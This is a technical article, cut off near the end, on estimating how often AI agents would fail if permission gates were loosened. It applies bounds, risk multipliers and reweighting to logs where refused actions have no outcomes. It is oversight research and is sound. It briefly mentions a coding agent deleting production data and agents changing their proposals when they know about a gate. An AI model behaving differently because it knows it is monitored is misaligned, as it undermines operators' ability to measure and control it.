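# Estimating how often AI agents fail under wider permissions when refused actions have no outcomes

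## What permission logs record and which failure rate they miss

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases or sending messages. For each action, it issues a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. Some calls can do damage, so organisations that run agents often place a gate between the request and its execution. The gate may be a person who approves or refuses the call, a fixed rule ("never touch the live database"), or a classifier, which is a second model that scores how risky the call looks.

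When a permission gate refuses an agent's action, the action never runs and has no outcome. The operator's record of how often the agent fails therefore covers only approved actions. Anyone who wants to loosen or remove the gate needs a failure rate that also includes the refused ones.

Operators want that figure, and so do insurers, certifiers and the courts that allocate liability, according to Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026). Their framework, *AGENT-RISK*, uses an agent's existing logs to judge a change to the agent before anyone makes it. They mention one provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data.

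### One session of a coding agent

In a made-up session, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a discount that the checkout page miscalculates. The agent proposes five actions.

| Step | Proposed action | Gate | Outcome on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the discount code and its tests | approved | no failure |
| 2 | Edit the discount code | approved | no failure |
| 3 | Run a script that rewrites the price table in the live database | refused | none |
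| 4 | Run the same script on a test copy of the database | approved | no failure |
| 5 | Delete an old export folder to free disk space | approved | failure: the folder held the only copy of last month's invoices |

The gate made one clear mistake, at step 5. The log doesn't show whether it made another at step 3. The script might have corrected the price table or set every price to zero, and the log would look the same either way. The clean run on a test copy at step 4 suggests that the script would have worked, but a test copy rarely matches the live database exactly.

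Step 4 happened only because of the refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), which tests gates for agents that use tools, defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its inputs and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". A rejected call never runs. The agent receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it may make a new plan. Zhao and colleagues call this a retry gate, as distinct from a stopping gate, which ends the session at the first call it rejects. Had the shop used a stopping gate, the session would have ended at step 3, with the invoices still in existence and the discount still wrong.

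Logs from commercial agents have a similar structure. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, exports its tool activity as a stream of events. Elastic's *Claude Code*, which documents an integration that collects these events, lists one event for the permission decision (accept or reject, and its source) and another for the execution (success or failure, duration, parameters). Anthropic gives the source field separate values for decisions that came from the configuration, from a hook (a script that the operator attaches), from a user's permanent or temporary choice, and from a user who rejected or aborted the call.

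An analyst can misread such a log because "success" in an execution event means only that the tool ran without an error. The deletion at step 5 was a success in that sense, while a mistyped command that does nothing counts as an execution failure. The operator needs to know whether the action led to something unacceptable, and that information has to come from another source, such as a customer's complaint, an audit, or the discovery that a backup is missing.

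Systems sometimes refuse an action because they could not complete a check on it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its desktop agent Cowork uses a classifier to check certain calls and denies a call when the check cannot run or finish. When a gate crashes in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the software instead records the error and lets the call through. Both refused and approved cases may therefore include some that no gate examined. Analysts should separate these cases out where they can, because a refusal caused by a network fault carries no information about danger.

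A log can also easily omit when a failure happened. Zhao and colleagues show that we cannot tell from a log that records only whether harm occurred during a session whether a proposed stop would have prevented it. If the shop's log had stored only "one failure" for the whole session, nobody could tell later whether the invoices disappeared before or after step 3.

### Three ways in which outcomes go missing

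The operator has a record of the call refused at step 3, its inputs, the time and the decision, but not the outcome. *POLAR* (2026), a study of a gate for tool-calling agents, counts all 1,745 decisions in which the gate blocked one of six agents on retail, airline and telecom tasks. The recorded reason was "no candidate" for 910 of these, "external side effect" for 833 and a depth limit for 2. Retail had the most blocks, with 662, which *POLAR* attributes to over-blocking of tools for returns and exchanges. Because the blocked calls were not independently labeled as harmful or benign, a high count could reflect either a dangerous agent or an overly strict gate, and *POLAR* draws no conclusion from the counts about how much harm the gate prevented.

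A log contains less evidence about a tool that the operator never granted than about a refused action. If the shop's agent cannot e-mail customers, it proposes no e-mails, so the log contains no refused e-mails to count. An analyst could read the logged tasks in which an e-mail would have been useful, but would have to guess both what the agent would have sent and what would have happened as a result. For a refused action, the log already records the proposal, so the analyst has to guess only the outcome.

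The permission log has no entry for a task that the operator withholds entirely. The shop may never have given the agent payroll work, for example, or access to the warehouse software. Those decisions may well be the most cautious ones the shop has made.

An operator can count refused actions, so it knows how many outcomes are missing and how much weight they have in the total. For withheld tools and tasks, the size of the gap is unknown. Cases can also move from one group to another. If an agent's instructions mention that the gate refuses database scripts, the agent may stop proposing them. The log then has fewer refusals, although nobody has learned anything about the scripts. Zhao and colleagues keep the gate out of the agent's prompt because an agent that knows about a gate may act differently before the gate does anything.

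### The rate under review and the rate without it

For each proposed action, let A = 1 if the gate approved it and A = 0 if the gate refused it. Let Y = 1 if the action fails when it runs and Y = 0 if it does not. A failure is an outcome that the operator has declared unacceptable in advance, such as data loss or an unauthorised change. Refused actions also have a value of Y, which records whether they would have failed if they had run. Statisticians call this a potential outcome.

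The failure rate under review is then P(Y=1 | A=1), the share of approved cases that fail while the gate is in place. The failure rate without review is P(Y=1), the share of all proposed cases that would fail if every one of them ran. An elementary rule of probability connects them:

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | A=1) · P(A=1) + P(Y=1 | A=0) · P(A=0)

We can compute three of the four quantities on the right side of the equation from a log, but not P(Y=1 | A=0), the failure rate of refused cases.

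In a made-up log of 10,000 proposed actions, most are routine, such as reading files, running tests, or editing code on a branch. The others are consequential, meaning they change something the operator could not easily undo.

| Kind of action | Proposed | Approved | Refused | Failures among approved | Failure rate under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 7,800 | 200 | 39 | 0.5% |
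| Consequential | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 60 | 5.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 1.1% |

The operator tolerates a failure rate of 2% over all proposed actions and is thinking about removing the gate. The dashboard reads 1.1%. It is tempting to compare the two numbers and go ahead, but 1.1% is the rate for the 9,000 actions that the gate approved, and removing the gate would release the other 1,000 as well. With the numbers filled in, the equation becomes

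P(Y=1) = 0.011 × 0.9 + P(Y=1 | A=0) × 0.1 = 0.0099 + 0.1 × P(Y=1 | A=0)

and the last term is blank. Keeping the gate for another year would not fill it. A log ten times as long would pin down the 1.1% more precisely, and it would contain 10,000 refused actions without outcomes instead of 1,000.

The table gives good reason not to assume that refused actions would fail at the same 1.1% rate. Consequential actions make up 80% of the refused cases but only 13% of the approved ones, and among actions that ran, the consequential ones failed ten times as often as the others. Within each kind, a competent gate will also have refused the worse-looking proposals. But gates refuse many harmless actions too, as the over-blocking in *POLAR* suggests. The table is not enough to determine how these effects balance out.

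Early work on this problem in bail decisions defined "failure rate" differently, as the share of all cases in which the decision-maker said yes and things then went badly. In this log, that share is 99 out of 10,000, or 0.99%. It is a sensible measure of losses under the present arrangement, because a refused action cannot fail. But it is no better than the 1.1% as a forecast of the failure rate once the gate is removed.

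*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) states the assumption behind this notation, which is that the outcome of a case depends on the decision applied to it, not on who made that decision or on the decisions about other cases. The assumption is fairly harmless for loans, since whether one borrower repays has little to do with whether the next applicant got a loan. It fits an agent's actions less well. In the shop's session, approving step 3 would have removed step 4 and might have changed step 5. Treating the 10,000 actions as separate cases is therefore a simplification. It is good enough for seeing where the gap lies, but it becomes a real problem when the analysis is of whole sessions.

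### The change, the unit and the declared failure

The failure rate without review depends on choices that the operator has to make before anyone can measure it.

Start with the change. Removing the gate puts all 1,000 refused actions in play. Loosening it puts only some of them in play: if a new gate would approve everything the old one did plus 300 of the refused cases, the rate that matters covers 9,300 actions, of which 300 lack an outcome. Dropping the gate for routine actions alone involves 200 missing outcomes out of 8,000, or 2.5% of the cases, while dropping it for consequential actions involves 800 out of 2,000, which is 40%. The same log is nearly complete for one proposal and badly deficient for the other. (Consequential actions also fail at 5% with the gate in place, so an operator who applied the 2% limit to that group by itself would already be over it.)

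A stricter gate is much easier to evaluate than a looser one, because the log already holds the outcomes of everything the old gate approved. The analyst can remove the actions that the new gate would refuse and count what is left. If the new gate ends the session at its first refusal, the operator only has to specify how a stopped session counts. Zhao and colleagues record it as a failed task, keep whatever harm and cost had accrued, and add no harm afterwards. If the new gate lets the agent try again, the log has no record of what the agent would do next, because the old gate approved the action. A looser gate has the same problem as soon as it approves an action that the old gate refused. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend collecting logs under the most permissive gate that is still safe and using them to evaluate stricter gates. This is sound advice for a new deployment, but it does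 not help an operator who has spent a year logging under a strict gate and now wants to relax it.

If the agent is given a new tool, none of the 10,000 rows involve that tool, and the agent may also start using its existing tools differently. For example, an agent that gains e-mail might ask a customer for a missing detail that it would previously have searched for in the database. The log therefore gives no value for P(A=0) either, and the equation above can't be used until someone collects proposals from an agent that has the new tool.

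The failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted by action, session or task. Suppose the 10,000 actions came from 500 sessions of 20 actions each. If the 99 failures fell in 99 different sessions, 19.8% of sessions contained a failure. If they came in clusters of three, 6.6% did. In both cases, 1.1% of approved actions failed. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions bring five expected failures and, if the actions are independent, a 99.3% chance of at least one. An operator who can tolerate one lost folder per quarter should derive the acceptable rate per action from that limit. Counting by task gives yet another rate, since a task can run over several sessions and an early failure may be repaired before the work is delivered.

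The definition of failure matters just as much. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loss: the task fails, the agent carries out a policy violation (which they call harm), or the run uses too many calls or too much computing. In the shop's session, a stopping gate would have prevented the harm but caused the task to fail, so removing such a gate may well lower the rate of failed tasks while raising the rate of harm. An operator who doesn't define "failure" until after seeing the results can therefore report either a fall or a rise in failures. In the running example, "failure" means only data loss and unauthorised changes.

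### What a clean record is evidence of

Many schemes let an agent act without asking once it has had enough approvals without an incident. Taneja and Weber describe a ledger that keeps a separate count for each pair of a resource and a type of action. The count rises by one for every clean run that a human approved and returns to zero when the human rejects a proposal. When it reaches a set number, the agent may act without approval. Much of their discussion concerns how large that number should be, but they also raise an objection that applies whatever number is chosen. If the reviewer was catching the bad cases, they write, "a clean run is evidence about the reviewer, not about the agent". The ledger bounds the failure rate under review, but the operator needs to know the rate without review.

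Suppose one agent proposes something dangerous one time in ten, and its reviewer refuses those proposals and no others. A second agent never proposes anything dangerous, but its overcautious reviewer refuses one proposal in ten, more or less at random. Both logs show 90% of proposals approved, 10% refused, and no failures. Without reviewers, the first agent would fail on a tenth of its actions and the second on none.

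Resetting the count to zero after each refusal partly deals with this. Refusals then count against the agent, and an agent that often proposes dangerous things to an alert reviewer is unlikely to have a very long unbroken run of approvals. But the reset also discards the refusals, which were the best evidence against the dangerous agent, and lets it try again any number of times. If promotion takes ten approvals in a row and proposals are independent, that agent gets through any given run of ten with probability 0.9^10, about 35%. By Taneja and Weber's formula for the expected wait, it is promoted after about 19 proposals on average.

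Taneja and Weber cite the agent project OpenClaw, whose published roadmap describes users who switch to unattended mode once prompts come faster than they can read them. A reviewer who is nearing that point and approves everything at a glance hardly filters the agent's actions. The approved cases are then close to a fair sample of what the agent proposes, so a clean record would be evidence about the agent, though the lack of careful review would be worrying. The gap between 1.1% and the rate the operator wants therefore depends on how carefully the reviewer checked the actions behind those 9,000 approvals. A log that stores "accept" as the decision and "user" as the source has the same entry for an approval given after ten minutes of careful reading and one given by reflex.

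Taneja and Weber say they know of no way to close the gap from the ledger alone. That seems right for a ledger of counts. Closing the gap requires either an assumption about how refused cases compare with approved ones or new evidence about the refused cases.

### The same problem in bail and lending

This problem predates work on AI agents. D'Amour credits Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues with naming it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which examines whether predictive models could improve on judges' decisions to grant or deny bail. A judge who releases a defendant learns whether the defendant returns for the court date, but a judge who keeps the defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have returned. The paper defines data as selectively labelled when the observed outcomes are a consequence of human decision-makers' choices. Here, the released defendants are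 not a random sample of all defendants. To address this, the paper proposes a technique called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

Lending has the same structure. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that nobody can observe a default on a loan that the bank did not make. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that hoped to automate decisions on very small loans. He could check the model where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made those loans and the repayment data existed, but he had no such data for loans that only the model would have made. The same asymmetry exists between tightening and loosening the gate on an agent's tool calls.

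Research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. An operator makes a similar mistake by treating the 1.1% as the failure rate for all 10,000 proposals.

Missing outcomes have proved hard to correct for. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), which adds medical diagnosis to the examples, argues that the usual corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here even when no hidden factor influenced the decisions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) still treats the missing outcomes of detained defendants as an open problem for machine learning, and notes that every method for filling them in depends on unverifiable assumptions.

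Some differences between agents and defendants or borrowers make the missing outcomes easier to estimate, and others make them harder. D'Amour observes that nobody can rerun a human decision to learn how a loan officer would have decided the same case without the advice they had, and the officer may have relied on impressions that no file contains. A software gate has no such impressions, and the operator can rerun it on old cases if the log kept its inputs. The operator can also often try a refused action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment where the action has no real consequences, whereas a court cannot test a defendant's release this way. However, a bail hearing yields one decision about one person, while an agent keeps working after a refusal, and everything it does for the rest of the session may depend on that refusal.

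## Bounding the failure rate from the log alone

The log of 10,000 actions doesn't show how many of the 1,000 refused actions would have failed, but the number must be between 0 and 1,000. If none would have failed, the failure rate without review is 99 out of 10,000, or 0.99%. If all would have failed, it is 1,099 out of 10,000, or 10.99%. The true rate for these 10,000 actions lies between these two figures, however good or bad the gate was.

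### Worst-case bounds

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such limits from the same rule of probability that connects the rate under review to the rate without it. Replace the unknown P(Y=1 | A=0) with 0, then with 1, and the result is

P(Y=1 | A=1) · P(A=1) ≤ P(Y=1) ≤ P(Y=1 | A=1) · P(A=1) + P(A=0)

These are called worst-case bounds. Tightening them requires another assumption, because every rate between them is compatible with the log. Manski, an economist who began the formal study of such bounds in 1989, calls a quantity partially identified when the data and the assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

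The two ends of the range differ by the refused share, P(A=0), which is 10 percentage points here. A longer log under the same gate would not narrow this gap. Manski distinguishes it from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows.

| Kind of action | Refused share | Rate if no refused action fails | Rate if every refused action fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2.5% | 0.49% | 2.99% |
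| Consequential | 40% | 3.00% | 43.00% |
| All | 10% | 0.99% | 10.99% |

The operator can make some decisions from these figures. For consequential actions, the failure rate is 3% even on the most favourable assumption, which is above the 2% limit. For routine actions, the rate would exceed 2% only if more than 121 of the 200 refused actions would have failed, which few people who know the log would believe. For the log as a whole, the range includes 2%, so the operator can't decide.

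An operator who wants to loosen the gate rather than remove it can use the same arithmetic. If a new gate releases m of the refused actions, at worst 99 + m of 9,000 + m actions fail. This rate stays below 2% if m is at most 82, so the shop could have released any 82 of its 1,000 refused actions and stayed under 2% without assuming anything about them.

Critics usually complain that worst-case bounds are too wide. According to Manski, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar calculation in 1954 for surveys that some people do not answer, and Cochran later decided that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that bounds on treatment effects often include zero, which leaves open whether a treatment helps or harms. Manski answers that if credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept that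 they can't draw the conclusion they wanted.

For a permission gate, the complaint is serious when the share of proposals refused is large compared with the room left under the limit. The shop has 1.01 percentage points of room, so if its gate had refused 1% of proposals instead of 10%, it could have shown from the log alone that its failure rate was under the limit. An operator with a limit of one failure in 10,000 would need a gate that refuses almost nothing to do the same.

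Reporting only the bounds can also mislead. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that two data sets can have identical bounds even though one contains clear evidence of an effect in part of the population and the other contains none. The shop's overall range would still be 0.99% to 10.99% if all 1,000 refusals had concerned routine actions, though that log would be much less worrying. It therefore makes sense to report the bounds for each kind of action, next to the observed rates.

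The method also needs an outcome with a known minimum and maximum. The failure rate qualifies because each action either fails or doesn't. The average financial loss per failure qualifies only if the operator can cap the loss from a single action. Whole sessions with retries are harder still. Zhao and colleagues, who apply Manski's bounds to agent logs, could not decide about either of two retry gates using only a log of 7,200 sessions.

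### Assuming that refused actions are at least as risky

Most people would now assume that the actions a gate refused are at least as likely to fail as those it approved, since a gate exists to stop dangerous actions. The monotone-risk assumption applies this idea to actions with the same recorded features: P(Y=1 | A=0, x) ≥ P(Y=1 | A=1, x) for every set of features x.

In the running example, the only recorded feature is the kind of action. Approved routine actions failed at 0.5%, so at least 1 of the 200 refused routine actions would have failed. Approved consequential actions failed at 5%, so at least 40 of the 800 refused ones would have failed too. Adding these 41 failures to the 99 on record raises the lower bound from 0.99% to 1.40%. The upper bound is still 10.99%.

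This is a modest gain, but it rules out the dashboard's 1.1%. If we ignored the kind of action and applied the overall 1.1% to all 1,000 refused actions, we would expect only 11 failures among them. The expected number is 41 because the gate mostly refused consequential actions. (Reweighting the approved cases also gives 1.4%, but as an estimate of the rate itself rather than as a lower bound.)

The assumption can be wrong. Some gates refuse by surface features, such as the word "delete" in a command, so they stop the deletion of a temporary file but approve a script with a harmless name that overwrites a customer table. In the shop's session, the gate refused a database script that would probably have worked and approved the deletion that destroyed the invoices. Careful human review can have the same effect. Reviewers tend to refuse what they don't recognise, so they may stop unusual but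 harmless actions, while the failures come from familiar commands that they approved without checking closely.

If refused actions are safer than approved ones, the lower bound goes back to 0.99%, and an operator who assumed otherwise will have overstated the smallest possible failure rate. That mistake is unlikely to cause an accident, but it could help keep a useless gate in place.

### The risk multiplier

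Instead of only assuming that refused actions are riskier, the operator can ask how much riskier they would have to be to change the decision. Let k be the risk multiplier, the number of times as often that refused actions would fail as approved actions with the same recorded features. The 41 failures expected at k = 1 become 41k, and the failure rate without review is

(99 + 41k) / 10,000

| Risk multiplier k | Failures among the 1,000 refused | Failure rate of refused consequential actions | Failure rate without review |
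|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 41 | 5% | 1.40% |
| 2.46 | 101 | 12.3% | 2.00% |
| 3 | 123 | 15% | 2.22% |
| 10 | 410 | 50% | 5.09% |
| 20 | 820 | 100% | 9.19% |

The rate reaches the operator's limit at the break-even value of k, about 2.5. The formula doesn't hold above k = 20, where all the refused consequential actions fail and their rate can't rise further. If the multiplier for routine actions alone rises further, to 200, all the refused routine actions fail too, and the total reaches the worst case of 10.99%.

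A break-even multiplier is hard to interpret without knowing which features were used to calculate the baseline failure rate. The break-even point is 101 failures among the refused actions, or 10.1% of them, whichever features are used. That is about 9.2 times the overall rate of 1.1%, but only 2.5 times the rate for approved actions of the same kind. The refused actions are equally dangerous in both comparisons, but the second already accounts for most of them being consequential. A break-even multiplier of 9 from a log with no useful features therefore doesn't show that the decision is safe.

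### Arguing for a range of multipliers

The operator can't estimate k from the log, so they have to argue for a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes precedents in bail and lending. Researchers have tested a bail algorithm under several assumptions about how much more often jailed defendants would have missed court than released ones did. Credit analysts have long scaled the default rate of accepted applicants to guess the rate among rejected ones.

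The best starting point for choosing the multiplier k for an agent's gate is the information used in the gate's decisions. The multiplier reflects any information that influenced those decisions and bears on the risk but is missing from the recorded features. If a classifier scores only the tool name and its inputs, and the analyst uses the same information, little is missing and a k close to 1 is easy to defend. Refusals caused by a network fault should also have a k of about 1. But a developer who reads the whole script and remembers that the price table has no backup knows a good deal that the log doesn't contain.

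The recorded features also help in judging how large a given k is. A k of 10 would match the tenfold difference between consequential and routine actions, so the reviewer's private knowledge would have to separate dangerous consequential actions from safe ones as sharply as the split between consequential and routine separates actions in the whole log. Only a very good reviewer could do this.

k is also easier to judge as a count. At the break-even value, about 98 of the 800 refused consequential actions would have caused data loss or an unauthorised change. People who have worked with the agent can say whether one in eight sounds high or low, even if they have no opinion about a multiplier of 2.5.

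A range of 1 to 2 gives a failure rate between 1.40% and 1.81%, which would allow the operator to remove the gate. A range of 1 to 5 gives 1.40% to 3.04%, which doesn't settle whether to remove it. An operator who wants to remove the gate will probably prefer the narrower range, so the operator should write down the range and the reasons for it before working out the break-even value. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" describes this trade-off, in which stronger assumptions give more definite but less credible conclusions.

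### Limited unobserved confounding

Unobserved confounding occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome. Rambachan and colleagues limit its size through δ(x), the failure rate of refused cases with features x minus that of approved cases with the same features. The analyst sets a lower and an upper limit for δ(x). Setting both limits to zero assumes no unobserved confounding, while allowing any possible value gives the worst-case bounds. Limits proportional to the approved failure rate give the risk multiplier, and setting the lower multiplier to 1 gives the monotone-risk assumption.

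The failure rate for features x is then the approved rate plus the refused share times δ(x). For consequential actions at k = 3, the approved rate is 5%, the refused share is 40% and δ is 10 percentage points, so the failure rate is 5% + 0.4 × 10 points = 9%.

With only two kinds of action, this adds little to the arithmetic above. Real logs record many features of each action, and few actions match on all of them. Rambachan and colleagues therefore fit one model for the chance of approval and another for the failure rate of approved cases, and use separate parts of the data to fit the models and to compute the bounds. They correct the estimates so that the bounds are affected mainly by the product of the two models' errors, which limits the effect of moderate errors in both.

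They tried the method on 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Worst-case bounds on the default rate for all applications would be roughly 0.7% to 67%, which is too wide to be useful to a lender. With multipliers between 1 and 2, the bounds on a credit score's average squared error were much tighter, at 0.138 to 0.182.

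The study also found that, among funded applications, the score's error was 24% larger for people below the median income than for people above it. Including unfunded applications could eliminate this difference, but only if the analysis allowed them to default at least 1.69 times as often as funded ones with the same features. Readers can judge whether this break-even value is plausible.

The method assumes that every kind of case has some chance of approval, but gates for agents often have absolute rules. Suppose that 100 of the 800 refused consequential actions were scripts for the live database, which the gate never approves. With no approved scripts, there is no failure rate to multiply, and anywhere from 0 to 100 of the refused ones could fail. Even with k = 1 for everything else, the failure rate without review could then be anywhere from 1.35% to 2.35%, a range that includes the limit.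 An operator should list such actions separately before using a multiplier.

Analysts can sometimes set the limits on δ(x) without choosing a multiplier. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use a proxy outcome that is also available for refused cases, such as whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another loan. This works if the proxy matches the true outcome as often for refused cases as for approved ones. Comparing similar cases handled by different decision-makers can also help. Manski describes three clinicians whose records limit patient survival to between 0.4 and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.5 and 1. If their patients are alike, survival must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6.

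### Comparing gates when the failure rate is unknown

Sometimes the operator only needs to know whether a different gate would be better than the current one. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that it can be possible to answer this definitively without assuming anything about the outcomes of refused cases. They study decision rules that affect two groups of people, and judge each rule by its share of wrong decisions in each group and how unequally it treats the groups.

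To test an existing rule, Liu and colleagues fill in every missing outcome so that the rule's decision is correct, which makes the rule as hard to beat as possible. If another rule still does better for both groups without being less fair, it does better whatever the missing outcomes are. When such a rule exists, they construct one that guarantees the largest possible improvement in the worst case.

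Here is a simplified version for gates, with no groups. Suppose that a classifier would approve all 100 actions of some type, and that the log comes from human reviewers who let 80 of them run, of which 60 failed. Even if the other 20 were all harmless, the classifier would be wrong about 60 actions, while a gate that refused all 100 would be wrong about 40. If some of the 20 would have failed, the classifier would be wrong about more actions and the gate about fewer. The operator can therefore reject the classifier for this type of action without knowing how many of the 20 would have failed.

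The approach doesn't give the failure rate an insurer might ask for. It covers only yes-or-no outcomes and treats every wrong decision as equally bad, whereas most operators would rather refuse ten harmless deletions than approve one that destroys the invoices. It also requires some observed failures and some observed successes for every set of features, so it has the same problem with absolute rules. Liu and colleagues were still developing software and empirical applications when they wrote the paper.

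### Sampling error

The calculations so far have treated the log's percentages as exact, but if the 10,000 actions are a sample of what the agent will propose in future, the bounds are uncertain. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 0.10 percentage points for the lower bound of 0.99% and about 0.31 points for the upper bound of 10.99%.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish two kinds of 95% confidence interval. The first covers the whole range between the bounds, and extends each end by 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.80% to 11.60%. The second covers only the true failure rate, and can be slightly shorter. When the range is wide, the true rate can't be close to both ends, so sampling error matters at only one of them. The analyst can then use 1.645 standard errors, which gives 0.83% to 11.50%.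 An operator usually wants the second interval, since the decision depends on the true rate.

Either way, almost all of the width comes from the refused actions. If the log were ten times as long with the same percentages, the interval for the whole range would shrink only from 0.80%–11.60% to about 0.93%–11.18%.

The shorter interval needs adjusting when a gate refuses almost nothing, because the true rate can then be close to both ends at once. Imbens and Manski make it widen smoothly to the ordinary interval as the refused share approaches zero. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general result depends on an unnoticed condition about how precisely the width can be estimated, and proposed alternatives. Imbens and Manski had checked their assumptions for missing outcomes, so the problem mainly affects other uses of the method.

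Sampling error matters more for the estimate that uses the risk multiplier, k. The 41 expected failures are calculated largely from the 60 failures observed among approved consequential actions, and k magnifies any error in that number. At k = 2 the estimate is 1.81%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.12% if we treat the numbers of proposed and refused actions as fixed and the actions as independent. The same allowance for sampling error lowers the break-even value of k from about 2.5 to about 1.75, so the operator who could defend a range of 1 to 2 would no longer be safely under the limit. If several failures tend to occur in the same session, the allowance has to be larger. A longer log reduces the sampling error by giving a more precise failure rate for approved actions, but it provides no further evidence about k.

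## Reweighting approved cases when the reasons for refusal are recorded

If an operator could justify a risk multiplier of exactly 1, the estimated failure rate without review would be a single figure, 1.40%, subject to sampling error, rather than a range. This estimate comes from giving some approved cases more weight than others, a correction first devised for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. It is correct only if the log meets two conditions, ignorability and overlap.

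### Ignorability and overlap

Ignorability means that once we know a proposal's recorded features x, its refusal tells us nothing more about whether it would have failed:

P(Y=1 | A=0, x) = P(Y=1 | A=1, x)

Suppose the log records four features of each proposal: the command, its target, the user's request and the gate's score. The agent twice proposes to delete the same export folder, after the same request and with the same score, and only one of the deletions runs. If a network fault stopped the other, or a stricter reviewer was on duty, the deletion that ran is fair evidence about the one that didn't. But if the reviewer refused because they remembered that the folder had no second copy, ignorability fails.

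Dropping a feature can also break the condition. Without the user's request, a deletion the user asked for looks the same in the log as one the agent chose on its own, although a reviewer would have approved most of the requested ones. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, call ignorability unrealistic in many applications but treat it as a starting benchmark.

Overlap means that every kind of case has some chance of approval. The approval probability e(x) must be above zero for every combination of features x (command, target, request and score) that the agent proposes. For whole sessions, Zhao and colleagues also require that everything the agent would read under the new gate had some chance of appearing under the old one. Even when overlap holds, a log can lack evidence. If reviewers approve some kind of command one time in 500 and the agent has proposed it 50 times,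 the log probably contains no approvals to learn from.

### Weighting by approval probability

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed weighting each observed case by one divided by its chance of being observed. This method is called inverse probability weighting. For a gate, the weight is 1/e(x), and the estimate is the sum of A·Y/e(X) over all n proposals, divided by n.

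In the shop's log, the gate approved 7,800 of 8,000 routine actions, so each approved one gets a weight of 8,000/7,800, or about 1.03. It approved 1,200 of 2,000 consequential actions, so each approved one gets a weight of 2,000/1,200, or about 1.67, and represents itself and two-thirds of a refused action. Weighting raises the 39 routine failures to 40 and the 60 consequential failures to 100, for a total of 140 failures in 10,000 proposals, or 1.4%, compared with 1.1% on the dashboard.

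The weights cancel the gate's selection. The gate approves cases with features x at a rate of e(x), so weighting each approved case by 1/e(x) restores these cases to their original share. The calculation doesn't require a theory of why actions fail. The standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 1.1% to 1.7%. If both conditions held, the operator could remove the gate and expect to stay under the 2% limit.

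### Predicting the missing outcomes

An outcome model is an alternative to reweighting. The analyst uses the approved cases to estimate m(x), the failure rate for features x, then averages m(x) over all proposals, including the refused ones. Here m is 0.5% for routine actions and 5% for consequential ones, so the average is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%.

The two answers agree because the log has only one feature with two values, so both methods use the same counts of proposals, approvals and failures. With thousands of different commands, the analyst has to fit a statistical model for e(x) or m(x), and either model can be wrong.

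The doubly robust estimator uses both. It is the mean over all proposals of

m(X) + (A/e(X)) · (Y − m(X))

For a refused case, A is 0, so the formula reduces to the prediction m(X). For an approved case, the formula adds the prediction's error, weighted so that approved cases also represent similar refused ones. The total is therefore the outcome model's estimate plus a correction for its estimated error.

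Two deliberately bad models show what this achieves. Neither uses the kind of action. The outcome model predicts 1.1% for every action, and the approval model gives each one a 90% chance of approval.

| Outcome model | Approval model | Predicted failures | Correction | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 140 | 0 | 1.4% |
| right | wrong | 140 | 0 | 1.4% |
| wrong | right | 110 | +30 | 1.4% |
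| wrong | wrong | 110 | 0 | 1.1% |

When the outcome model is right, its errors average out to zero within each kind of action, so the weights don't matter. When only the approval model is right, the weighted errors total −48 for routine actions and +78 for consequential ones, and their sum adds the missing 30 failures. When both models are wrong, the calculation gives the same figure as the dashboard.

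*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) gives the exact size of the error as the average, over all cases, of the outcome model's error times the proportion by which the weight falls short. Consequential actions make up a fifth of the cases. For these, the bad outcome model is 3.9 points too low and the weights are a third too small, so the estimate is 1.3 points too low. Averaged over all cases, and with a little more from routine actions, this gives the 0.3-point difference between 1.4% and 1.1%. The product is zero if either error is zero, and very small if both are small.

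### Two wrong models

The doubly robust method can be less safe than its name suggests. Kang and Schafer tested it on an artificial population with a true mean of 210, in which half the outcomes were missing and the observed half averaged 200. They made both models slightly wrong. The predictions still correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct models, and an analyst running the usual diagnostic checks would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

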